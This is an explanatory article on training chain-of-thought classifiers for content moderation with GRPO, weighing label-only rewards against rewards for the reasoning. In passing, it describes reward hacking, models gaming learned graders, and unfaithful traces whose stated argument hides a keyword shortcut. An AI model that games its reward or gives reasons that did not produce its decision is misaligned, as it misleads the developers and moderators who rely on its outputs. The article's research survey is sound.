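# Process and outcome rewards for chain-of-thought reasoning in classification

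## How a model that reasons before classifying is trained

A reasoning classifier is a language model that writes out its reasoning before sorting its input into one of a fixed set of categories. Online platforms use these models to moderate posts, and AI companies use them to screen what people ask chatbots and what chatbots reply. Researchers use similar models, which pick the better of two answers, to help grade other models. Developers who train a reasoning classifier have to choose whether to reward only the category or the reasoning as well.

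OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two freely downloadable classifiers, mentions a video-game forum that wants to sort posts about cheating. Suppose the forum's policy lets members discuss cheating but bans them from offering, requesting or linking to cheating software. A member posts, "Aimbot for ranked, never been caught, twenty dollars, message me." (An aimbot is a program that aims a player's weapon automatically.) The classifier receives the policy and the post. It writes that an aimbot is cheating software, that a price and an invitation to buyers make the post an offer, and that the policy bans offers. It then labels the post "violates".

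The text before the label is the chain of thought, or reasoning trace, and the reasons it states for the label are the rationale. Real rationales are sometimes very short. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, reproduces the verdicts of two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on a joke about the Holocaust. Both models chose the labels "religion" and "sexual-content", and each added a one-line explanation in its own words. A score based only on the labels would be the same for both replies.

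Some notation helps. Let x stand for everything the model receives (the instruction, the policy and the post), r for the reasoning it writes, and y for the label. The model produces r one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and then produces y. Because each token involves a random draw, the same post can lead to different reasoning on different runs, and sometimes to a different label. The probability of a label is therefore an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

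P(y | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(y | x, r) = E_r[P(y | x, r)]

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, apply this identity to moderation tasks at Meta. They observed that P(y | x, r) tends to be near 0 or 1 because the trace usually already contains the conclusion. If seven of ten sampled traces argue for "violates" and three for "allowed", the average probability of "violates" is about 0.7, even though each trace alone gives a value near 0 or 1. A platform that removes posts scoring above some threshold needs this graded score. On one of Meta's tasks, averaging over sampled traces raised the share of violations caught at 90% precision by three to five percentage points, and using more than four samples added little.

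The identity also shows that training can raise the probability of the right label either by making the model more likely to write reasoning that leads to that label, or by making the label more likely regardless of the reasoning. Accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these two effects.

### Imitation first, then reward

Developers commonly begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example responses. Each response is a reasoning trace followed by the correct label. Training makes each token of the response more probable given the input and the preceding tokens, by minimising −Σ_t log P(o_t | x, o_1, …, o_{t−1}), where x is the input and o_t is the t-th token of the response. A 200-token trace with a one-token label contributes 200 terms for the reasoning and one for the label, so this stage mostly teaches the model to write reasoning like that in the examples.

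Imitation requires someone to supply the reasoning traces, though, and the model copies their faults as well as their strengths. Even labels without traces are slow to gather. Liu and colleagues report that Meta's expert reviewers, after a couple of months of training, produce a few hundred labels a week. Reinforcement learning needs only the labels. The model writes its own responses, a scoring rule grades them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI trained the internal predecessor of gpt-oss-safeguard this way, rewarding it for matching human experts' correct judgments. Many developers use both methods. The moderation model in *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) learned basic skills by imitation and then went through reinforcement learning aimed at hard cases.

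### One GRPO update

The usual algorithm for the second stage is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict how well a response will score, and credits the response for scoring above the prediction. GRPO drops the second model and compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same input.

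1. Sample a group of G rollouts for the same x. A rollout is one complete response, reasoning and label together. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
2. Score each rollout. In the simplest case R_i is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each R_i.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R).
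5. Change the model so that every token in a rollout with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and every token in a rollout with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to A_i.

The full version limits updates in two ways. Clipping limits how much an update can gain from changing a token's probability, and a penalty term pulls the model back towards a reference copy of itself, though Liu and colleagues got better results without the penalty. If every rollout in the group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that post.

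Suppose now that the classifier produces four rollouts for the aimbot post.

| Rollout | Reasoning | Label | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A price and an invitation to buyers make this an offer, and the policy bans offers | violates (right) | 1 | +1 |
| B | The member writes carelessly, and careless writers usually break rules | violates (right) | 1 | +1 |
| C | The member is only discussing cheating, which the policy permits | allowed (wrong) | 0 | −1 |
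| D | A price and an invitation to buyers make this an offer, and the policy bans offers | allowed (wrong) | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Software that divides by G − 1 when it computes the standard deviation gets ±0.87, with the same signs.) GRPO therefore reinforces the silly argument in B as strongly as the good one in A. It also makes the good argument in D less likely, because the model reasoned correctly but then gave the wrong label. As *VeriGate* (2026) points out, label-only GRPO gives every step of a rollout the same advantage.

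Dividing by the standard deviation makes lucky guesses on hard posts count for more. If only one of the four rollouts had the right label, its advantage would be +1.73 and the other three would get −0.58 each, regardless of the quality of the correct rollout's reasoning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses this as one of the method's biases, since advantages grow when scores in a group vary less.

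Rollouts like B and D are common enough to matter, at least in mathematics, where researchers have measured them. *FAPO* (2025) calls right answers reached by guessing or skipping steps "flawed positives", and cites earlier work that put their share as high as 50% in some cases. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) took rollouts that had ended in the right answer, kept the first 90% of each trace, and had the model write new endings. Where the problem was hard and the original trace short, only 74% of the new endings were right, so the first 90% of the trace often had not settled the answer. They also found that many rollouts with wrong answers contained reasoning from which the model could still reach the right one.

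Label-only GRPO can favour correct reasoning on average, even though its reward depends only on the final label. The four-rollout example shows what can happen in one group, but training averages over many thousands. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculated this average in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Let p be the share of traces whose reasoning is correct, α the chance that correct reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the chance that incorrect reasoning does. For large groups, the expected advantage is (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for a rollout with correct reasoning and −p(α − β)/σ for one with incorrect reasoning, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO therefore favours correct reasoning on average as long as α exceeds β.

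The strength of this effect depends on the gap between α and β, which tends to be smaller in two-label classification than in mathematics. Bad reasoning seldom produces the right number in a maths problem, but it produces the right one of two labels about half the time. Suppose p is 0.5 and α is 0.95. If β is 0.1, a plausible figure for a maths problem, the formula gives average advantages of about +0.85 and −0.85. If β is 0.5, as for a coin-flip between two labels, they shrink to about +0.50 and −0.50. Training still favours good reasoning, but less strongly, and a far larger share of the individual rewards goes to rollouts like B.

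### Rewarding the label, rewarding the reasoning

An outcome reward depends only on whether the label is right, while a process reward depends on the reasoning. The distinction became standard for language models after Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two on school arithmetic in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They also counted imitation of written-out solutions as process-based feedback, since it trains the model on every step, and imitation of bare answers as outcome-based. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) writes the outcome reward as 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise, and the process reward as a sum of scores r_t for the successive steps. Bista lists a correct answer with invalid reasoning among the common failures of reasoning models, and names outcome-only reward as the likely cause.

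Process rewards come in two forms that behave quite differently in training. One scores each step separately. Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. They treated every step before the mistake as correct, and the mistake and every step after it as incorrect. This gave them 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions, which they used to train a process reward model that scores new steps automatically.

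In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO normalises the step scores across the group and then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. If a trace has three steps with normalised scores of +0.5, −1.2 and +0.3, tokens in the first step get −0.4, those in the second −0.9 and those in the third +0.3. The first step is therefore penalised despite its own positive score, though less than the second.

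The other form grades the whole trace with one number. Liu and colleagues used a language model as the judge, asking it, for example, whether the reasoning had correctly compared two profile images according to a rubric. A whole-trace score applies equally to every token, as a label reward does, so it cannot single out the faulty sentence, but it can change the ranking of rollouts. In the aimbot example, a competent judge that graded only the reasoning would give A and D a 1 and B and C a 0, and the advantages of B and D would change sign. Developers usually add such a score to the label reward rather than use it as a replacement.

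### What "good reasoning" can mean

People who argue about what makes reasoning good often have different properties in mind. Reasoning is sound if the stated reasons are true, relevant and support the label. It is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the label in the model. It is sufficient if a reader can recover the label from the reasoning alone. The aimbot post can illustrate how reasoning can lack any one of these properties and still have the other two.

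Suppose the model labels a post as a violation because the account is new, and its trace reads "This account is two days old, and posts from new accounts violate the policy". A reader can infer the label from the trace, and the trace accurately describes how the model chose it. But the reasoning is unsound, because the policy has no rule about new accounts.

Suppose the trace gives the good argument from rollout A, but the model labels any post containing the word "aimbot" as "violates", including one that asks how to report a cheater. The argument is sound and sufficient, but it is unfaithful because the keyword determined the label and the discussion of prices and offers had no influence. Reading this one trace carefully would not reveal the problem, but an experiment could, such as changing the post and checking whether the label changes when it should.

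A trace is insufficient when it stops too early, as in "The member names a price for an aimbot. The policy has rules about cheating software." Both statements are true and support the label, and both may have helped produce it. But the trace omits the deciding step, so someone who reads only these two sentences cannot tell what the policy's rules are or whether selling the program breaks them. A trace that leaves out enough of what mattered also starts to mislead, which makes it hard to separate insufficiency from unfaithfulness. The truncation test of Qian and colleagues comes close to measuring sufficiency, but the reader in that test is the model itself, which can still see the question.

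Papers use these words inconsistently. Liu and colleagues, for example, use "faithfulness" to mean how well the model follows its instructions, not whether the trace reflects what caused the label.

Researchers disagree about which of these properties training should aim at, and they favor four main approaches. The first is to reward only the label, because good reasoning gets labels right more often and labels are easy to check. The second is to reward sound reasoning directly, because a right label can rest on reasons that no moderator would accept. The third is to leave the reasoning ungraded, so that the model has no incentive to write what a grader likes and the reasoning stays useful as evidence. The fourth is to reward the model only when the label follows from the reasoning it wrote.

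OpenAI took the third course with gpt-oss-safeguard. According to *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the company put no direct optimization pressure on the chain of thought, and it warns users that the traces can therefore contain invented policy language. Someone who held the first view might have trained the classifier the same way, since both views base the whole reward on the label. But if an inexpensive grader of reasoning made the labels more accurate, only the third view would give a reason not to use it.

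## The case for rewarding only the label

A label is very easy to check. If a moderator has already decided that the aimbot post breaks the rules, scoring a rollout only requires comparing the model's label with the moderator's, and nothing in the model's reasoning can change the result of that comparison. Grading the reasoning takes either a person, who is slow, or another model, which makes mistakes. Those mistakes do more damage in training than elsewhere, because GRPO makes high-scoring outputs more probable. For example, the classifier will learn to quote the policy at length if the grader gives high marks to any trace that does so.

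People who favour a label-only reward also argue that a model may find reasoning that works better than what its graders would approve. Suppose a grader checks that every trace cites the rule about offers. It might give a lower score to a trace that instead recognises a sales pitch from the phrase "never been caught" and concludes "violates". If that reasoning works better on disguised adverts, a label-only reward will reinforce it, while the grader's score will discourage it.

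Rewarding only the label can make sense even if some rollouts reach the right label for bad reasons, because Wen and colleagues calculate that label-only GRPO still usually favours correct reasoning on average. Uesato and colleagues found that process- and outcome-based feedback gave about the same final-answer accuracy in arithmetic. If the goal is accurate labels, grading the reasoning seems to add work for little benefit.

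### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known success of this approach, a model called R1-Zero that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with GRPO and no imitation stage. A response earned one reward for a correct answer and another for placing its reasoning between the required tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and a majority vote over several answers raised it to 86.7%. The traces grew longer, and the model began checking its work and trying alternatives. The researchers had skipped imitation because they suspected that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. The result is consistent with that suspicion, but it doesn't show how well a good process reward would have worked.

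DeepSeek avoided process reward models because its researchers had seen learned reward models lead to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken more computing power and complicated the procedure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retells the project's history, adds two reasons that DeepSeek gave for abandoning an early attempt. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

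The last two reasons are much weaker in moderation. The aimbot trace has three obvious steps, and anyone can read the policy to check whether it bans offers. The gaming problem remains, but it affects learned graders in general, and DeepSeek avoided learned outcome models on reasoning tasks for the same reason. A classifier's developers have labels, so they need neither a learned process model nor a learned outcome model. Even a label that a language model assigned in advance may be wrong, but the rollout cannot influence it.

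DeepSeek also made exceptions when training the later R1 model. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because people preferred the result. They also used a safety reward model that scored the entire response, including the reasoning. For helpfulness, they scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. Only R1-Zero is therefore a clean example of leaving the content of the reasoning unrewarded.

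### Step rewards that did not work

An appendix to *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) is unusually useful because it reports failed experiments, which seldom get written up. This group, which is separate from the Meta moderation team, built two tasks. In one, the model calculates the price of a dish from a chain of price comparisons, or outputs "Unknown" if a link is missing. In the other, it outputs yes or no depending on whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. The second task is two-label classification, but it requires 15 inference steps, many more than the aimbot case.

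The researchers tried many ways of rewarding the reasoning:

- They split traces into steps at sentence ends, at line breaks or at explicit step tags.
- They scored the steps with an LLM judge, with rules that matched intermediate values, or with heuristics based on entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token.
- They gave the label reward to the answer tokens and the process reward to the reasoning tokens, or gave the reasoning tokens a weighted mixture of both.

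None of these produced a useful learning signal on either task, in any of three small models. Each step reward that looked plausible suited only one of the two tasks. The appendix gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how close any variant came to working.

Label-only GRPO often failed on these tasks too. On the price task, all three models ended up answering "Unknown" to everything, which is right half the time. Results were somewhat better on the yes/no task, where the researchers also tried two remedies. The first was to train the model on easier problems before harder ones. The second, their own method, added a correct reasoning trace to every group of rollouts so that the group always contained a success to learn from.

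| Training method | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-3-0.6B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only GRPO | 50.3% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| Easier problems first | 89.0% | 87.0% | 90.7% |
| Correct trace added to each group | 78.3% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| Both remedies | 81.7% | 94.0% | 92.3% |

The second row supports the label-only view better than the failed step rewards do. The reward still ignored whether the reasoning was sound, and accuracy rose by 12 to 39 percentage points because the model began with problems it could sometimes solve. On the price task, however, starting with easier problems did not help the smallest model, and it failed for the 3B model when those problems were slightly too hard.

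The "Unknown" failure is a concern for anyone training a classifier. On a platform where 95% of posts are harmless, a model that labels everything "allowed" is right 95% of the time, and a group of identical labels gives GRPO no training signal. Developers can reduce this problem by rebalancing the training posts. In content moderation, the reasoning can also collapse under a label-only reward.

### Choosing among finished answers

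Much of the published evidence on outcome and process reward models comes from using them to choose among a model's answers, rather than to train the model. The model answers a question several times, a reward model scores the finished answers, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared four reward models in this role on ten-option exam questions from 14 fields, including law, health and engineering.

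Two of the four were outcome models, trained on whether each answer was right, and the other two were process models, trained on labels for the individual steps. Within each pair, one model gave only scores and the other wrote a critique before giving its verdict. The table shows accuracy when each method chose among 16 answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta.

| How the system chose | Accuracy |
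|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.2% |
| Outcome model, scores only | 65.4% |
| Process model, scores only | 65.6% |
| Outcome model, written critique | 70.0% |
| Process model, written critique | 64.3% |

A single answer was right 50.3% of the time, and choosing perfectly among several answers would have raised that to about 86%. The score-only models tied, so step labels gave no benefit there, and the outcome model that wrote critiques clearly won. In mathematics, where people had labelled the steps, Lee and colleagues found the more familiar result that the score-only process model beat the score-only outcome model.

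They trace the difference partly to the length of the reasoning. Process models usually learn to treat everything after the first mistake as wrong, so they reject traces that make a mistake and then recover. In one mathematics benchmark, 15.3% of solutions contained a wrong step and still reached the right answer. A longer trace also gives a process model more chances to misjudge a step. Lee and colleagues prove that a process model's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome model's error stays bounded. The result for outcome models is weaker because the proof assumes that their noise does not depend on length. In the measurements, however, process models did fall behind as traces got longer.

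The quality of the step labels also mattered. When the researchers flipped some of the human step labels in the mathematics data, the score-only process model performed much worse. Outside mathematics, the labels came from another language model.

These results are weaker evidence for label-only training than the word "outcome" suggests. The winning model read the whole trace and was instructed to verify the solution step by step. When the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, the outcome models did much worse, so they were using the reasoning. A developer who trained on such a model's score would be giving a process reward to the whole trace. The comparison favours one overall score over a score for each step, but it does not support ignoring the reasoning.

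Training also differs from selection in ways that support rewarding only the label. A system choosing among finished answers needs a model to estimate which is right, but during training the developer has the correct label and can check each answer's label exactly. Selection leaves the model that writes the answers unchanged, whereas training pushes it towards answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, so a reward model that selects well may still be a poor training reward. The critique-writing outcome model also took over 100 times as long per answer as the score-only ones, which adds up over millions of rollouts.

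Lee and colleagues themselves recommend the score-only process model for short traces with clean step labels, at least when the system has to respond quickly. Moderation traces are often short enough, but clean step labels are much harder to get because most platforms record what a moderator decided and not each step of the argument.

### Whether one score can replace many

One objection to rewarding only the label is that the reward contains very little information. If a ten-step argument ends in the wrong label, the reward does not show which step failed. Learning from outcomes therefore seems to require far more data than learning from step-by-step feedback.

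Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that this need not be so. In their setting, each trace has H steps and a hidden rule gives every step a reward. A learner with process supervision sees all H rewards, like an itemised bill, while a learner with outcome supervision sees only the total. The second learner can look for a step-scoring rule whose sums match the observed totals as closely as possible, and then treat the fitted scores as if they were real. If it uses those scores to predict how well some new way of reasoning would do, its error is at most about

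H^{3/2} · √(C · log(M/δ) / N)

where N is the number of traces, M the number of candidate scoring rules and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The important quantity is C, which measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new way of reasoning takes any particular step, in any particular situation, more often than the training data did.

To see why C matters, suppose the data came from flipping a coin between two options at each of ten steps, and the new policy always takes the first option. If the situation at each step does not depend on earlier choices, each step the new policy takes appears in the data half as often as it does under the policy itself, so C is 2. The full ten-step sequence appears in only one trace in 1,024. Earlier analyses suggested that the amount of data needed by a learner who sees only totals would depend on the 1,024, but Jia and colleagues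 showed that it depends on C instead.

Shared situations limit how much errors in the fitted scores can cancel out. The rule could overrate step two and underrate step seven by the same amount, and the totals would still look right. But if many different beginnings lead to the same situation, and many different endings follow it, the total error before that point must be nearly the same for every beginning. Otherwise, some combinations of beginning and ending would give visibly wrong totals.

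In the theorem's summary, outcome supervision is no harder "up to polynomial factors in horizon", but those factors can be large. The error bound grows as H^{3/2}, where H is the horizon, or number of steps. The data needed to hold the bound steady therefore grows as H³, so doubling the number of steps can multiply the data by eight. The factor H³ is 125 for a five-step trace and a million for a 100-step one. This is far better than exponential growth, but the extra data could still be expensive for a developer. The true requirement may be lower, since Jia and colleagues leave open whether the factors can be removed.

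The theorem also fits language models less well than it first appears. It covers data collected in advance, while GRPO keeps generating new rollouts, a case Jia and colleagues leave to future work. The coverage assumption is a bigger problem. A language model writes token by token, so the "situation" at each step is all the text so far, and two traces share it only if they are identical up to that point. In the coin-flip example, C would rise from 2 to 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The two kinds of supervision remain comparable, but the guarantee becomes weak for both. It weakens less when traces are short, because they have fewer places to diverge.

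"Outcome" also has a broader meaning here than in the label-only argument. It means any total for the trace, and the researchers include a score for the overall quality of the reasoning. The theorem therefore compares a total with its itemised parts. It is a separate choice whether that total should reflect the reasoning or only the label.

### Step rewards made from labels

The same work shows how to compute step rewards from labels alone. Each step's reward is the change in the share of the model's continuations that end in the right label. Suppose that share is 60% when the model starts from the aimbot post alone. It rises to 90% after a sentence noting that a price and an invitation make the post an offer, so that sentence gets +0.3. A vague second sentence lowers the share to 80% and gets −0.1. The model then gives the right label, which raises the share to 100% and gets +0.2.

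Each of these rewards is the step's advantage, meaning the expected score after the step minus the expected score before it. (GRPO's advantage compares whole rollouts instead.) The three add up to 0.4, which is the final score of 1 minus the starting 0.6. For every trace, the step rewards add up to the label reward minus the same constant, so maximising one also maximises the other. Jia and colleagues prove that this holds whichever policy supplies the continuations.

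Rewarding each step with its raw percentage, known as its Q-value, does not work. The total reward for the trace above would be 0.9 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 2.7. A trace with five steps at 90% would total 4.5, even though it ended in the wrong label. Jia and colleagues constructed a case in which maximising Q-values leaves the model at least a third of a point below the best possible score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

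Supporters of the label-only view can therefore use advantage rewards to get some step-by-step feedback without a judge of reasoning. Like rewards for the label alone, advantage rewards don't measure whether an argument is sound. On the aimbot post, the sentence "careless writers usually break rules" earns a positive reward if it makes the model more likely to answer "violates".

### How far back a label can reach

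Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, gives the strongest theoretical case against relying on outcomes. Later steps can repair an early mistake or spoil a good start, so the final result says less about a step the further back it lies. Let Δ² measure how different the model's position is after a good step and after a bad one, and suppose each later step preserves at most a fraction η of that difference. With k steps still to go, telling the good step from the bad one takes at least

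n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^k · Δ²)

scored outcomes, where ε is the tolerated error. The requirement grows exponentially with k. Turned around, the formula gives a critical horizon of about ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η) steps, beyond which n outcomes cannot reliably evaluate a step. With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps if η is 0.9 and about 32 if η is 0.7.

Sampling more rollouts for the same problem has limited benefit because they tend to contain the same mistakes. If their results have correlation ρ, even an unlimited number is equivalent to only 1/ρ independent rollouts. Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 on school arithmetic problems, so a large group of rollouts was equivalent to roughly two independent ones.

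This is consistent with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which is useful when C stays moderate, because Emadi studies processes in which C grows exponentially with length. Which case applies to a real classifier is an empirical question. The main checks of the decay formula used artificial chains with known values of η, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how quickly the signal fades in a language model's reasoning.

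The exact value of η matters less for short traces. For a step five steps from the label, with Δ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the minimum is about 48 outcomes if η is 0.7. If η is only 0.3, so that each step destroys 70% of the signal, the minimum is about 3,300, which is still a small number of rollouts for a training run. At 100 steps and η = 0.7, the minimum would exceed 10^16. The best theoretical argument for step rewards therefore applies to long proofs but has little force for a five-sentence moderation decision.

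Emadi also identifies a weakness in the usual way of adding up step rewards. A model that gets 99% of its steps right averages 99 correct steps out of 100, but if the steps fail independently, it produces a flawless 100-step argument only 37% of the time. Over five steps the figure is 95%, so this problem, too, is minor for short traces.

Having only two labels weakens the signal further. In the earlier example, correct reasoning succeeds 95% of the time, while incorrect reasoning succeeds 10% of the time in maths and 50% with two labels. By the χ²-divergence, the measure Emadi uses, the two kinds of reasoning differ by about 8.0 in maths and 0.81 with two labels, so the outcome carries roughly a tenth as much signal with two labels. A couple of dozen independent rollouts would still usually distinguish them. But if a shortcut gets the label right as often as sound reasoning does, as when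 one keyword appears in every violating post and in no others, no number of labels will distinguish the two.

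## The case for rewarding sound reasoning

When there are only two labels, a right label is weak evidence of sound reasoning. Suppose a classifier produces 100 traces, half with sound reasoning and half with flawed reasoning, and that the sound traces end in the right label 90% of the time and the flawed ones 50% of the time. Then 45 traces are sound and right, and 25 are flawed and right. A label-only reward goes to all 70, so about 36% of the rewarded traces contain flawed reasoning.

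When the task calls for an open numerical answer, flawed reasoning might reach the right number only 2% of the time. Out of 100 traces, one flawed trace would then earn the reward alongside the 45 sound ones, and the flawed share of rewarded traces would fall to about 2%.

Flawed reasoning can be right more often than a coin flip. If most posts on a forum that mention an aimbot are adverts, a trace that relies on the keyword alone might be right 80% of the time. Flawed traces would then earn about 47% of the rewards.

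Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, analyse the same problem for multiple-choice questions. They write the chance that flawed reasoning ends in the right answer as

(1 − λ) · s + λ/n

where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the chance of picking the right option for some other bad reason, such as the alternatives looking silly. Extra options shrink only the second term. A moderation policy usually fixes n at two, but a developer can still lower s through the choice of training examples.

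Their experiments suggest this helps. They cut ten-option exam questions down to two options, trained two small models on them, and tested the models on ten-option questions. The models scored 49.4% and 39.9% when the one remaining wrong option was the least tempting, and 53.2% and 47.0% when it was the most tempting. On the cheating forum, the equivalent would be to add posts where the keyword is misleading, such as a member asking how to report an aimbot seller. If that pushed the success rate of flawed traces down to 20%, their share of the rewards would fall to 18%, without anyone grading the reasoning. But this works only against shortcuts the developer has thought of, and Guo and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answers, not the quality of the reasoning.

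Researchers who measured the reasoning got conflicting results. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), answer-only training on questions combining text and images raised accuracy but also made right answers with inconsistent reasoning much more common. A stricter score that accounts for this inconsistency stayed at 47.4%, the same as before training. Ranking the correct rollouts for each question by their reasoning, and rewarding the better ones more, raised it to 54.7%. Wen and colleagues used a similar score, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Answer-only training improved that score at every number of attempts they tried, up to 1,024. Neither result comes from two-label classification, where Wen and colleagues' formula predicts a weaker push towards correct reasoning.

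### Reasons that people highlight

Researchers were training text classifiers on reasons long before language models generated any. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had people highlight the phrases in film reviews that showed whether the reviewer recommended the film. A classifier normally needs many reviews to learn which of the hundreds of words in a review explain its label, and the highlights narrow the possibilities.

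For each highlighted phrase, Zaidan and colleagues made a copy of the review without it. They trained the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copy, by a set margin. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. Highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for three of the four annotators and increased it about four and a half times for the fourth. Unlike most later rewards for reasoning, the method made the label depend on the stated reasons, because the classifier had to be less confident without them.

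Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) report in *What to Learn, and How* that later attempts mostly failed to repeat the gain in accuracy. Their own methods added 3% on a reading-comprehension task and 0.4% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They also studied why human rationales, given as highlighted text, help so little. On the reading task, BERT, an early language model, got 68% of the questions right from the full text and 74% from the highlighted sentences alone, so the highlights contained useful information. But the advantage vanished once about 40% of the highlighted words were missing, so a model has to reproduce the highlights quite accurately to benefit. About a quarter of the human highlights also led the model to the wrong answer, including on some questions it would have got right from the full text.

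Annotators could also spend their time labelling more examples instead of highlighting the passages that support a label. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, compared the two using models that classified pathology reports by where in the body a cancer had started. Adding 96,679 highlighted passages as extra training examples raised accuracy from 88.5% to 88.8%, while adding the same number of new labelled reports raised it to 90.3%. With a stronger model the gap was smaller, with 90.4% for passages and 90.8% for reports. However, the comparison did not account for annotation time. A highlight averaged 14 words and a report nearly 600, and an expert who has already read the report may need only seconds to mark the passage.

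The experiment on hate speech is the closest of these to moderation. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained BERT to predict the label and to concentrate its attention on the words that annotators had highlighted. (Attention weights control how much the model draws on each word.) Their model scored 0.539 for overlap with the human highlights, against 0.222 for the best alternative. Its labels hardly improved. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.682, against 0.674 for ordinary BERT and 0.699 for the best competitor.

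The model's attention matched human reasons more closely, but those reasons did not clearly have more effect on its predictions. Deleting the words it attended to most lowered its confidence by 0.417, compared with 0.447 for ordinary BERT. People may still prefer explanations from models trained this way. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), human judges rated explanations more highly when the model had trained on human rationales. Nearly two decades after the work on film reviews, there is fairly good evidence that training on highlighted reasons improves explanations, but the evidence that it improves accuracy is poor.

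### Right answers with wrong steps

When Uesato and colleagues studied the question in language models, they measured the reasoning separately from the answer. Their "trace error" is the share of correctly answered problems where the solution contains at least one wrong step. In one example, a model calculating how many face masks a man uses in two days wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrived at the right answer, 12.

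The best-known result from this work, a fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%, compares two different models. The 14.0% belongs to PaLM-540B, an earlier Google system prompted with only a few worked examples. The comparisons within the experiment are more informative. In the answer-only runs below, the model repeatedly wrote solutions and trained on those that reached the right answer. Each system sampled 96 solutions per test problem and picked one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model.

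| Training | How the system picked | Trace error | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Answers only | Outcome reward model | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 3.4% | 12.7% |
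| Imitation, then process reward model | Process reward model | 3.8% | 12.9% |

The first two rows contain the main result. Answer-only training got almost as many answers right as imitation, with one to four tokens of human input per problem instead of hundreds. But its correct answers contained wrong steps far more often. The small differences near the bottom of the table mean little, because the annotators checked only 200 problems per model and often disagreed. For example, the 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to find an error and 22.8% if one was enough.

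The lowest trace error came from a reward model trained only on final answers. Uesato and colleagues found that this kind of model's scores agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. In mathematics, rewarding final answers substitutes for rewarding correct steps because wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. They warn that this may not work in other domains, and two-label classification is an obvious case where it could fail. If 36% of the right labels come from flawed traces, a reward model trained on labels will learn from many examples of bad reasoning marked as good.

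Sound reasoning may also help a system identify which decisions to leave to someone else. When the models could decline the 30% of problems on which the reward model's confidence was lowest, the imitation-trained system's error rate fell by a factor of five, from 14.1% to 2.7% with the process reward model, while the answer-only system's fell by a factor of three. That difference would matter to a platform that sends doubtful posts to human moderators, although Uesato and colleagues offer sound reasoning only as a possible explanation for it.

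School arithmetic no longer challenges the best models, so the percentages are dated. The distinction between the two error rates still matters, and anyone who cites this work to argue that answer-only training is good enough is relying on only one of those rates.
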